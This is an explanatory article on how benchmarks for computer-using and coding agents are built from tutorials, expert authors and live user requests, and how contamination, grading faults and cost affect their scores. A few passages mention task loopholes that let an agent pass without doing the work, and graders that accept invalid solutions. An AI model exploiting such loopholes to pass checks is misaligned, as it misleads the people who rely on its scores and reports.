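Grading was less reliable. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge success from the last five screenshots of an attempt. On 114 OSWorld attempts, its verdicts matched those of OSWorld's own graders 79.8% of the time. Most disagreements involved tasks with several conditions that the final screenshots didn't fully show.

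These tasks were written for training agents, where such faults do less harm than in a test. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage of (R − m)/s, where R is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. It then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. If a task is impossible and every attempt correctly scores zero, s is also zero and the method leaves the task out. A benchmark has no equivalent safeguard, so impossible tasks lower the highest score an agent can reach, as they did in SWE-bench Verified.

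### A lean towards basic tasks

Most tutorials are written for beginners, so tasks based on them tend to cover what beginners need. Choosing examples by views and votes, as Xie and colleagues did for OSWorld, adds to this bias because the most popular questions tend to be ones that many beginners share. It also favors commonly used functions, whereas the main advantage of a manual is that it covers rarely used ones too. Computer science students who had not used the programs before solved 72.4% of the OSWorld tasks, with a median time of under two minutes.

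Other benchmarks also tend to use common or simple tasks. In early 2025, Yan and colleagues found that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 75.1% of the MCPWorld tasks. They attribute this high score partly to the task set, which consists mostly of everyday tasks. *WorkArena++* (2024), an extension of WorkArena, describes the original tasks as "extremely simplistic and trivial for humans" and adds 682 harder ones.

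Spider2-V shows that tutorials can also lead to demanding tasks. Its tasks use professional software, and 86 of them take more than 15 actions. GPT-4o solved 1.2% of those 86, compared with 38.8% of the tasks that need five actions or fewer. But a tutorial usually stays close to one product, and much office work consists of moving information between several. Xie and colleagues ran out of examples of that kind of work. To get long tasks, Shen and colleagues relied on people's experience with the software, and their human testers needed an average of 67.5 steps per task.

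### When the solution steps are public

Like public code, public instructional text is very likely to be in training data. It also tends to reveal more than a bug report does, since a tutorial's purpose is to give the steps. Every Spider2-V task file includes links to the pages the task came from. One task is to find how many bike stations in Austin are active, and its file links to Google's beginner's guide to querying public datasets in BigQuery, the company's data warehouse. Outsiders can use the links to check how far a task differs from its source, but anyone preparing an agent for the test can also use them to see exactly what to study.

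It isn't clear how much this exposure raises scores. None of the papers behind these benchmarks compares tasks whose tutorials were in a model's training data with tasks whose tutorials were not. Cao and colleagues come closest, with two experiments that put the information in the prompt:

- GPT-4o solved 16.2% of tasks when the instruction included the steps, and 11.3% when it gave only the goal.
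- On a subset of tasks, supplying relevant passages from the official documentation raised its score from 11.4% to 14.4%.

These gains are modest, considering how much help the agent got. The agents of 2024 often chose the right button but clicked in the wrong place, which a tutorial could not fix. The results may be a poor guide to current agents, which control the screen far better. Text in the prompt also differs from text seen in training, which a model may retain only in part.

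Shen and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the procedure is not enough. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.4% of the Linux tasks in their benchmark, 62.5% of the Windows tasks and 54.2% of the macOS tasks, even though LibreOffice and several of the other programs work in much the same way on all three systems. The tasks differ between systems, so the comparison is rough, but missing knowledge of the applications is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

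### Training agents on the same manuals

Developers also deliberately train agents on manuals and tutorials, partly because it is cheap. Yoon and colleagues report that an earlier project, AgentTrek, turned web tutorials into about 10,400 verified demonstrations for an estimated $5,727, or roughly 55 cents each. OpenCUA instead employed 634 annotators for six months to collect about 22,000 tasks. VideoAgentTrek applies AgentTrek's approach to instructional videos. OSWorld's tasks came from the same kinds of material, so an agent can train on the source of a test task without seeing the task itself.

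Yoon and colleagues studied this with two small open models that operate computers, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA. Before training, GPT-5.4 wrote practice tasks from the manuals, and each agent practised separately for each application. During the test, software found the five manual sections most relevant to the task, and a larger model, Qwen3.6, turned them into a plan for the agent to follow. The scores below are averages over five runs. The last column shows whether Xie and colleagues list the program's official documentation among their sources.

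| Application | UI-TARS-1.5, before and after | EvoCUA, before and after | Official documentation among OSWorld's sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 14.5% → 34.0% | 32.8% → 37.0% | Yes |
| Impress | 38.2% → 45.4% | 36.0% → 45.3% | Yes |
| Writer | 40.9% → 44.4% | 46.1% → 50.4% | Yes |
| GIMP | 53.9% → 60.8% | 80.0% → 81.5% | No |
| VS Code | 56.5% → 66.1% | 66.1% → 76.5% | No |
| Slack | 26.7% → 49.3% | 32.7% → 51.3% | Not in OSWorld |

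Across the five OSWorld applications combined, UI-TARS-1.5 rose from 36.8% to 47.3% and EvoCUA from 47.5% to 53.7%. The gains were not consistently larger for the three LibreOffice programs than for GIMP and the code editor VS Code, as they should have been if they came mainly from studying the pages the test tasks came from. EvoCUA gained most on VS Code, for which Xie and colleagues list forums and videos but no official manual. This evidence is indirect, since forum answers often repeat what a manual explains, but it fits with the agents having learned how the programs work.

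A separate experiment with UI-TARS-1.5 on Calc suggests that most of the benefit came from having a plan during the test. Training alone raised the score by 0.4 percentage points, the plan alone by 11.1, and both together by 19.6. The 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, because Calc has only 47 tasks, which makes each worth 2.1 points, and Yoon and colleagues ran the training-only and plan-only versions just once each. The agent had also trained with plans, so testing it without one may understate what it learned.

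Even the plan's benefit may not come entirely from the manual. When Yoon and colleagues gave the planner five random sections instead of the relevant ones, the trained agent still solved 27.7% of the Calc tasks, compared with 14.9% without a plan. The planner, Qwen3.6, has 27 billion parameters and the agent has 7 billion, so the larger model's plans could help regardless of which sections it read. However, giving the planner the sections ranked sixth to tenth for relevance brought no improvement. These were also single runs, too noisy to show how much the manual contributed.

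Training on a manual is better described as legitimate learning than as contamination. Companies write manuals so that users will learn from them, and an agent that learns to use a program from its manual gains a real ability that carries over to other tasks in that program. It becomes contamination if the practice tasks include the test's tasks or close copies of them, such as a tutorial exercise with the same file and goal. Yoon and colleagues mention two other systems, ZeroGUI and DART, whose developers trained them on tasks derived from benchmarks, which is much closer to contamination.

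Their study leaves some doubt because they report no comparison between their generated tasks and OSWorld's. The Slack results are better evidence. They wrote those 30 test tasks without using the manuals, partly because they suspected that OSWorld tasks were already in existing agents' training data. The gains on Slack were larger than on OSWorld as a whole, but the set is small and a model judged the results from screenshots.

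If an agent has studied a program's manual, its score on that program can mislead readers who take it as a measure of how the agent would handle unfamiliar software. The score is also hard to compare with that of an agent without the same preparation. Developers could make such comparisons fairer by stating which manuals and tutorials they used for training and which their agents can consult during the test. To measure how well agents handle unfamiliar software, benchmark makers need programs that the agents have not studied, such as the ones Shen and colleagues built.

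## The case for tasks written by experts

The most direct way to get tasks that agents have not encountered is to have people write new ones. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it called for "new benchmarks built by experienced software developers specifically to test model capabilities".

When an author finishes a task written for a benchmark, no public repository or tutorial contains the solution, so a model trained before then can't have memorised it. The author also knows that the agent will see only the instruction, and can write the grader to match. They should notice if a test relies on a function name that the instruction never mentions, as in the faulty Pylint task.

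Experts can also write tasks based on work that nobody publishes. Banks don't post their valuation models online and law firms don't post their advice to clients, so benchmark makers can't collect tasks from these documents. But a former banker or lawyer can write a task much like the ones they used to do.

In practice, the authors are not always experts in the work they describe, and many of them start from public material.

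### Four ways of finding tasks for OSWorld 2.0

Most tasks in OSWorld's successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), involve several applications, a kind of task for which Xie and colleagues had found too few examples online. The 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original set. In one that involves filing an expenses claim, the agent has to read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, and respond to a message that arrives while it is working.

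People rarely publish complete workflows like this one, because they involve sensitive data, a company's own tools or the conventions of a particular field. XLANG Lab found that public material therefore leans towards introductory tutorials and isolated problems. The lab tried four ways of getting better material.

Interviews with practitioners produced good candidate tasks. The interviewers prepared with public job descriptions and a language model's list of typical operations. But interviews cost too much to do in large numbers.

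Questionnaires were quick to send out. They asked people to describe a task, supply the input files and specify the expected result. Few replies led to usable tasks, because respondents struggled to judge how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context.

A language model could propose tasks faster than any other source, but its proposals had unrealistic input files and often combined unrelated operations. They also didn't account for other valid solutions, which left loopholes in the grading. XLANG Lab ended up using the model only for ideas.

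About 90% of the final tasks came from the fourth channel, a small group of annotators that XLANG Lab trained. This is partly because XLANG Lab treated the annotators as its main source and the other channels as supplements. But the reasons it gives for the other channels' low yields are specific and would probably apply to other benchmark makers too.

XLANG Lab calls this channel "expert-style annotation". The word "style" matters because the annotators first had to learn each field by watching YouTube tutorials, reading official documentation and trying the software. They then drafted tasks from workflows in Reddit discussions, online tutorials or their own jobs. Much of the material behind OSWorld 2.0 is therefore the same kind of public text and video used for the original OSWorld, and a tested model may have trained on it. The annotators added the combination of steps and the data. A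 model may know how to use every program in the expenses task, but it can't have learned which receipt matches which charge.

The annotator who proposed a task also built its files, environment and grader. XLANG Lab made its own versions of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat, to avoid depending on live websites. It filled them with records with consistent names, dates and amounts. The graders check an average of 27 points in the final state of each task.

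A second annotator reviewed each draft for feasibility, overlap with other tasks and ambiguous grading. Once the task was running, a coding agent wrote tests for the grader, two people completed the whole task independently, and several leading agents attempted it. The agents' attempts revealed valid and invalid solutions that the annotator had not thought of. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route.

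In mid-2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark.

### Tasks from people's own work

Other benchmark makers recruit task writers who have done the job. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), each writer needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants got through. The writers turned something they had produced at work into a request, often with files attached, and a finished deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other experts then compare an agent's deliverable with the human one without knowing which is which.

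*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert labour, had its experts act out whole projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants or corporate lawyers took roles such as partner and analyst, while one expert played the client. They spent five to ten days on each project, sending emails, doing research and producing documents. Each of the 33 projects produced a "world" of 166 files on average. The experts then wrote tasks that an agent can only do by using those files, along with grading criteria and a correct answer for each task.

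For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for past projects that had taken them days or weeks. They rejected single edits, such as applying a colour filter to a video, and anything without a checkable result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" has no checkable result, but recreating a particular existing game does, because software can compare the maps and characters with the original. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark of command-line work, but less than 10% of the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*.

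METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, wrote its tasks to compare agents with people over a wide range of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combines three suites with a total of 170 tasks. SWAA has 66 tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST has software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has research engineering problems that each take a full day. METR has since expanded the collection to 228 tasks.

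| Benchmark | Who writes the tasks | How others check them | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | A small team of trained annotators | Two people complete each task; several agents attempt it | All 108 tasks, the websites and recordings of agents' attempts | Nothing |
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | A model screens each task; people review it five times on average | Instructions and files for 220 tasks | The other 1,100 tasks |
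| APEX-Agents | 256 experts from Mercor's marketplace | Several rounds of review; other experts redid 96 tasks | All 480 tasks, with grading criteria and answers | Nothing |
| Agents' Last Exam | More than 250 experts | First review, trial runs by engineers, final review by an expert committee | 150 of 1,490 tasks | 1,017 tasks, plus 323 still awaiting checks |
| METR's suites | METR staff and outside contributors | A person completed each of the original 170 tasks at least once | Problems and solutions for 34 of 228 tasks | Most of the rest |

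### Faults in tasks written for a test

If experts can match the instruction to the grader, their tasks should have fewer faults than tasks taken from repositories. The available figures suggest that careful review keeps serious faults down, but that experts make the same kinds of mistakes as those found in repository tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked graders from each occupation to judge the instructions. The graders rated about 89% of the tasks as well specified and about 8% as underspecified. In APEX-Agents, experts redid from scratch 96 tasks they had not worked on before. Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem with the instruction, grading criteria or descriptive data in 10% of these tasks. They corrected the problems and looked for similar ones in the rest of the set.

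METR made larger changes when it enlarged its collection. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition of another 40, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The 55 tasks are 32% of the original collection, which is close to the 30% that OpenAI considered broken in SWE-Bench Pro. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because rewording an unclear sentence counts as a change of definition even if the task was possible. But METR had already confirmed that a person could complete every one of these tasks, so that check alone evidently misses many problems.

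Tasks written for a test are easier to repair than tasks taken from old bug reports, such as a Django report from 2019, because the author is usually still available. In Agents' Last Exam, engineers who find a gap while building a task send the task back to the expert who wrote it.

Experts who write tasks to order can also keep adjusting them until models fail, which isn't a problem with tasks taken from repositories. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents could try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Testing drafts this way does help them find unclear instructions. But the best agent solved 24.0% of the tasks in January 2026, and it's hard to know how much of that low score reflects the difficulty of professional work and how much the choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that choosing tasks on which current models do badly biases any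 comparison with people. They wrote the short SWAA tasks before running any model on them, and dropped only the five that more than one person had failed.

### How close authors can get to private work

Experts can't simply hand over their employers' files. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. In APEX-Agents, 22 of the 33 projects involve only fictional organisations. The experts based these projects on their own experience, so the work may well be realistic, but a team produced the files for each one in a week or two.

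Task authors also tend to put everything the agent needs into the task. At work, people have to find out what a colleague meant and where the relevant numbers are. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

METR found a similar gap among people. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real issues from METR's private code, and the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The issues were also free of training contamination because the code had never been public. Tasks drawn from an organisation's unpublished work are as realistic as other repository tasks and as private as authored ones, but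 METR had only a handful of suitable issues.

### What authoring costs

Few benchmark makers report how long it takes to write a task, but some of the other work involved is known. For APEX-Agents, each project took its team five to ten days and led to 14.5 tasks on average, so each team member spent between a third and two thirds of a day per task before anyone wrote an instruction. Two people check each OSWorld 2.0 task by completing it, which takes more than three hours at the median. GDPval's 1,320 tasks received five reviews each, or about 6,600 in total.

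GDPval is also expensive to use. An expert takes over an hour to compare an agent's deliverable with a person's, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of the 220 public tasks. They offer an automatic grader as a cheaper substitute. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71%.

METR's largest known expense is paying people to attempt the tasks so it can measure how long each one takes. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A METR researcher, replying to a post by an HCAST task writer, put the cost at over $150,000. If all of that went on the original 170 tasks, it is nearly $900 per task, not including the cost of writing them.

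Longer tasks make this much worse. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of their time. METR's enlarged collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured times for only 5 of them. It estimated the others, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

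*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the post that prompted the researcher's reply, describes how such estimates can go wrong. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported the hours honestly, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

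These costs keep the sets small. SWE-rebench has 21,336 automatically collected tasks, while APEX-Agents has 480 tasks and OSWorld 2.0 has 108. With 108 tasks, a score of 20.6% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on each APEX-Agents task and still could not reliably rank the top two, which scored 24.0% and 23.0%.

### After the tasks are released

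Some benchmark makers publish the solutions to their expert-written tasks. Mercor released all of APEX-Agents, including the correct answers. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message in reply, so a model trained on the released files could memorize many of the answers as short pieces of text. XLANG Lab released recordings of agents attempting its tasks, and the successful ones are worked solutions. As with the packaged version of SWE-bench, these solutions could be in the training data of any model trained after their release.

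Publishing every task does let outsiders run and inspect the whole test, so the usual compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the rest private. Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks and report that these are representative of the full set.

They also plan to retire old public tasks over time and replace them with private ones. The 1,017 checked private tasks could replace the public set almost seven times. After that, the supply depends on experts continuing to contribute. Each replacement also makes the new public scores harder to compare with the old ones, as monthly updates do for SWE-rebench.

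A private set can also serve as a check on the public one. If a model has memorised published tasks, it should do worse when they are left out. METR tried this in March 2026, using its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

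METR found that leaving out the 34 public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

The drop looks like memorisation, but there are other explanations. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising a program or a model, which Opus 4.6 is also good at elsewhere. They also all count as eight-hour tasks, so leaving them out removes some of METR's limited evidence about long tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single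 task might have moved an earlier estimate for the same model from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### How private a private task is

The HCAST contributor also questions whether METR can know which tasks are private. METR gives each HCAST task one of four labels:

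- "Fully private" means that only METR has seen and used the task.
- "Public problem" means that the task is online somewhere but its solution isn't.
- "Public solution" means that both are online.
- "Easy to memorize" means that the solution is online and a model could easily learn it.

The last three labels show that a task in an authored benchmark may have been public before METR used it. Only 32 of the original 170 tasks were HCAST tasks labeled "fully private". METR's 2026 count of public tasks is much lower than this suggests, apparently because it includes only tasks whose solutions are also public.

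Even the "fully private" label relies on what METR knows. The HCAST contributor could have reused the idea elsewhere and posted a solution, or someone else could have summarised that solution on another site. The contributor did none of this, but says that METR would have had no obvious way to find out. An expert could also submit a public problem without meaning to, since someone who has taught or interviewed candidates for years will have favourite problems and may not remember which came from a textbook. The past projects that Sun and colleagues collect could have a similar weakness if some led to published papers.

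The date a task was written gives firmer protection against contamination. The contributor wrote the task in April 2024, so it cannot be in the training data of any model whose training ended before then, provided that the idea was new.

Using only the most private tasks is a possible remedy, but it makes the sets even smaller. When the contributor recalculated METR's trend with just the 32 tasks, METR's researcher replied that the smaller sample alone makes the error bars √(170/32), or about 2.3, times as wide. The 32 tasks were also too hard for any model before GPT-4, which left two years of data instead of six and widened the error bars on the trend by another factor of three, making the result about 6.9 times less precise overall. Adding back the short SWAA tasks, which METR created itself and has not published, brought the trend close to the original one, with a doubling time of roughly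 eight months. But the same researcher said that Claude wrote many of the SWAA tasks, so they are private but not entirely the work of experts.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds a private set. OpenAI keeps 1,100 GDPval tasks and develops some of the models that GDPval tests, so others have to take its word that the tasks stay out of its training data. The scores that Patwardhan and colleagues published come from the 220 public tasks, so others can at least try to repeat them. METR doesn't sell models, but it still has to send its private tasks to the companies that run the models. For open models, METR uses only hosting companies that agree to keep no record of the data, but outsiders can't easily check whether those companies comply.

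## The case for tasks taken from live users

Experts who write benchmark tasks have to imagine what people would ask an agent to do, while a company that runs an agent can use the requests its users send. Tasks made from those requests could show which jobs people give to agents and how they word them.

Real requests are worded very differently from the tasks in most benchmarks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared real prompts to coding agents with the instructions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real prompts, 88% stated the problem and gave little or no other information, compared with 7% of the benchmark instructions. The paper classed 87% of the real prompts as casual and 94% of the benchmark instructions as formal.

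When Kim and colleagues gave seven models realistic requests, the share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the models could change. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the request, which most real prompts leave out, helped substantially. The average drop is modest given how much shorter real prompts are. Some of it may come from tests that check details a short request omits. Deng and colleagues gave this explanation for GPT-5's drop on SWE-Bench Pro without the added requirements.

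Live requests also keep arriving. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for its users, counted 160,480 agent tasks on its site in one week. That is more than seven times the size of SWE-rebench's whole automatic collection.

New requests should also be free of training contamination. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, express this as a formula for a platform on which two agents attempt each user's task. If the user writes the task at time s, and the agents' training cutoffs are t₁ and t₂, then

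Requests from private sessions have a further advantage. They were never on the public web, so web crawlers could not have collected them.

### From 2,749 use cases to 184 tasks

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as personal assistants. Most benchmarks avoid tasks that need a login or a personal history, which excludes everyday requests such as paying back a friend or reordering the usual dinner. To find out what people ask for, the researchers turned to the Discord chat community for OpenClaw, an AI assistant for personal computers.

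They read through 2,749 use cases from this community, in a form that was already anonymous and paraphrased. They dropped a request if it:

- nearly duplicated one they had already kept;
- was impossible inside a simulated computer that always starts in the same state, such as "call my mom";
- needed an application other than the 17 they had built.

The researchers ended with 184 tasks, about one for every fifteen use cases. The last filter makes the selection depend partly on their interests, because they chose the 17 applications by talking among themselves as well as by reading the Discord.

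Jang and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code to build the applications, which are working copies of well-known services. Gringotts imitates Chase's online banking, HooliMail imitates Gmail, and HangryDash imitates the food-delivery service DoorDash. The copies are connected, so an order on HangryDash adds a charge at Gringotts and sends a confirmation to HooliMail.

All the accounts belong to Michael Scott, the fictional manager of a paper company in the sitcom *The Office*. A single file describes his finances, friends, routines and travels. Software expands it into 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and many other records, all consistent with each other. His trip to Philadelphia, for example, appears as a booking, two bank charges, two boarding passes, a calendar entry and several messages. The agent starts every task from the same saved copy of this computer.

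Jang and colleagues then rewrote the requests so that the people, restaurants, dates and accounts matched Scott's data. One finished instruction, which involves the payment service Zelle, begins "Zelle Pam a hundred bucks. She covered me last weekend." The rest of the instruction is to check first that Pam is among Scott's chat contacts and to add a memo to the payment. The opening could be a real message. The rest may be too, but these extra steps also give the grader more to check.

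A coding agent wrote the grading criteria, 6.5 per task on average. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task and ran it on the simulated computer. They confirmed that the people and places in the task existed on that computer, that an agent could find the answer, and that a screenshot could show whether each criterion was met. During the test, a Google model judges each criterion from the tested agent's actions and screenshots. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the tasks, but only 36% of those involving seven or more applications.

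These tasks stopped being live user data before Jang and colleagues applied the first filter. Paraphrasing had already removed the users' own words, and with them the evidence of how vaguely people ask. Rewriting then replaced the users' circumstances with Scott's, and the data never included the users' files or accounts. The tasks keep only the kind of job that somebody wanted done, so Jang and colleagues accurately describe each one as "inspired by" a real request. The filters also changed the mix of jobs. About 35% of the tasks involve one limited action, such as a payment, but the share among OpenClaw users' requests may differ.

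The original posts were also less private than sessions with an agent, because other members of the community could read them. The invented records protect better against training contamination. A model may have learned from the web who Scott's colleagues are, but one task is to find what he usually tips on food delivery, and the answer is only in his order history. However, Jang and colleagues have released the tasks, criteria and environment, so later models may have been trained on them.

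### Coding sessions at Cursor

CursorBench keeps more of the original requests. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, draws the benchmark's tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Its Cursor Blame tool traces finished code back to the request that led to it (*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, 2026). Cursor can therefore match a real request with code that an engineer kept.

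CursorBench tasks have short instructions but require large code changes. The median instruction has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

In one task, a program tries an operation up to three times. The engineer reports that the program ended with "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check a section of code and the logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The code looks reasonable because the fault is in esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form. The translated program doesn't clear the error from the first attempt, so it reports that error again after a later attempt has succeeded. A formal bug report written after the repair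 would probably have mentioned esbuild, which would have made the task much easier.

Cursor updates the tasks as its engineers' work changes. According to the changelog Cursor publishes with the scores, version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and repairing code. Later versions added planning, code review and, in 4.0, long jobs such as investigations. But Cursor chooses which categories to add, so the set isn't a random sample of sessions. It also represents a narrow group of users, engineers at a company that makes AI coding tools.

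### When the owner of the test also supplies training data

In its March 2026 report, Cursor described CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" because the tasks came from real sessions instead of public repositories. Four months later it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. In a note at the end of *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the model had an advantage on CursorBench because the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor called the exact impact "unclear" and left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement. It said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to the benchmark.

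Some CursorBench tasks come from work on that codebase. If the snapshot was taken after an engineer had finished one of those tasks, it probably contained the solution, just as a later copy of Django contains the username fix. If it was older, the model would still have been familiar with code that was new to other models. Cursor doesn't say whether the snapshot was taken before or after the work was done.

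The codebase got into the training data by accident, but Cursor also deliberately trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. CursorBench comes from the same kind of record, so even if the test tasks were left out, the data would still train a model on similar requests in the same product. That is legitimate preparation, but developers of rival models don't have the same data.

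Cursor's earlier model, Composer 2, had a milder connection to the test. When Cursor chose an existing model to build it on, it considered, among other measures, how well each candidate predicted its internal code. This doesn't put the code into the training data, but it favours models that suit the code behind some of the test tasks.

According to the market research firm IDC (2026), SpaceX now controls both Cursor and Grok. It therefore owns the test, the sessions the tasks come from and some of the models tested on them.

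The current leaderboard, for CursorBench 4.1, leaves out Grok 4.5 but includes its successors. Cursor also trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, and reports a score of 48.6% for it. The best score on the leaderboard is 65.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If shared ownership still gives the Grok models an advantage, it isn't enough to put them near the top, though outsiders can't tell whether 48.6% is itself too high. Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 includes CursorBench in its results chart, although the announcement left it out.

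Taking tasks from private user sessions therefore protects them from web crawlers but not from the company that holds them. That company is also best placed to notice a leak, and outsiders depend on it to disclose one, as Cursor did.

Like any private task, a live request reaches the company that runs the agent's model. Whether that company can train on it depends on its agreement with the agent's maker and on the user's settings.

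Kovuru and Jannu propose a platform that would convert an agent's failed attempt at a user's task into a training environment with the same starting state, the user's instruction and a grader. In their illustrative example, the conversion takes about 22 minutes. The ratings stay sound as long as they count only first attempts, but nobody could later reuse those tasks as a fixed test for models trained in the environments.

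### Asking users for tasks

Benchmark makers can also ask people to contribute tasks, without going through anyone's private sessions. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) tests whether a model can call the right software function with the right inputs, a basic skill for any agent. It combines functions and prompts from experts with others that users contributed.

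Gorilla, the project behind the leaderboard, released the user-contributed part in August 2024 as a "Live" version with data from companies. Salesforce describes the contributions as thousands of functions and prompts from hobbyists and enterprises. LLM Stats' *BFCL v2* gives the set's size as 2,251 items, each with a question, the available functions and an answer.

These requests have checkable answers because each concerns one small step. The grader parses the model's call and compares the function name and inputs with accepted ones. Multi-step tasks came only in the next version, so the live set tests one part of an agent's work. Like other published tasks, these requests may be in the training data of newer models.

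*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a Windows or Ubuntu desktop with some files, applications or websites already open. The user can add files before writing a task. Two agents attempt the task at the same time on identical machines, and the user decides which did better without knowing which models they are.

The tasks average 17 words. They are more ambiguous than those in OSWorld and two sets of web tasks, and more often have no single correct answer. Wang and colleagues also found signs that performance on familiar kinds of task doesn't fully carry over to other kinds. They divided 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's and recalculated the ratings for each group. The order of the agents changed, and UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

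The difference is larger for CoAct-1, an agent that both clicks and writes code. It solved 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified, but arena users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct, compared with 52.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues found that it often used code where clicking would have worked better, and that its errors didn't show on the screen. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so the 41.8% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

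### Judging requests that have no correct answer

A request such as "make this presentation look better" has no reference solution. Votes get around this by comparing two attempts. The usual method gives each agent a strength, and the probability that users prefer agent A, with strength a, to agent B, with strength b, is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Software estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. In the table Wang and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 1167 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 1140. That 27-point lead means users can be expected to prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about 54% of the time.

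That is too close to settle with the votes available. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that if two agents face only each other, the margin of error on the gap between them after n votes is at least 681/√n points. With 416 votes, the number Claude Sonnet 4 received against all its opponents, the margin would be at least 33 points. Each comparison also takes two agents several minutes and requires a person's attention, so precise rankings take a lot of time and effort.

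Users' judgements are fairly consistent. Wang and colleagues had three annotators label each of 100 recorded attempts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.78 for whether an attempt was correct and 0.72 for preferences.

Correctness had the greatest influence on the votes, but users sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request and made sensible progress. A high rating therefore doesn't show how often an agent finishes the job. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. A fixed test that allows no questions can't measure this preference.

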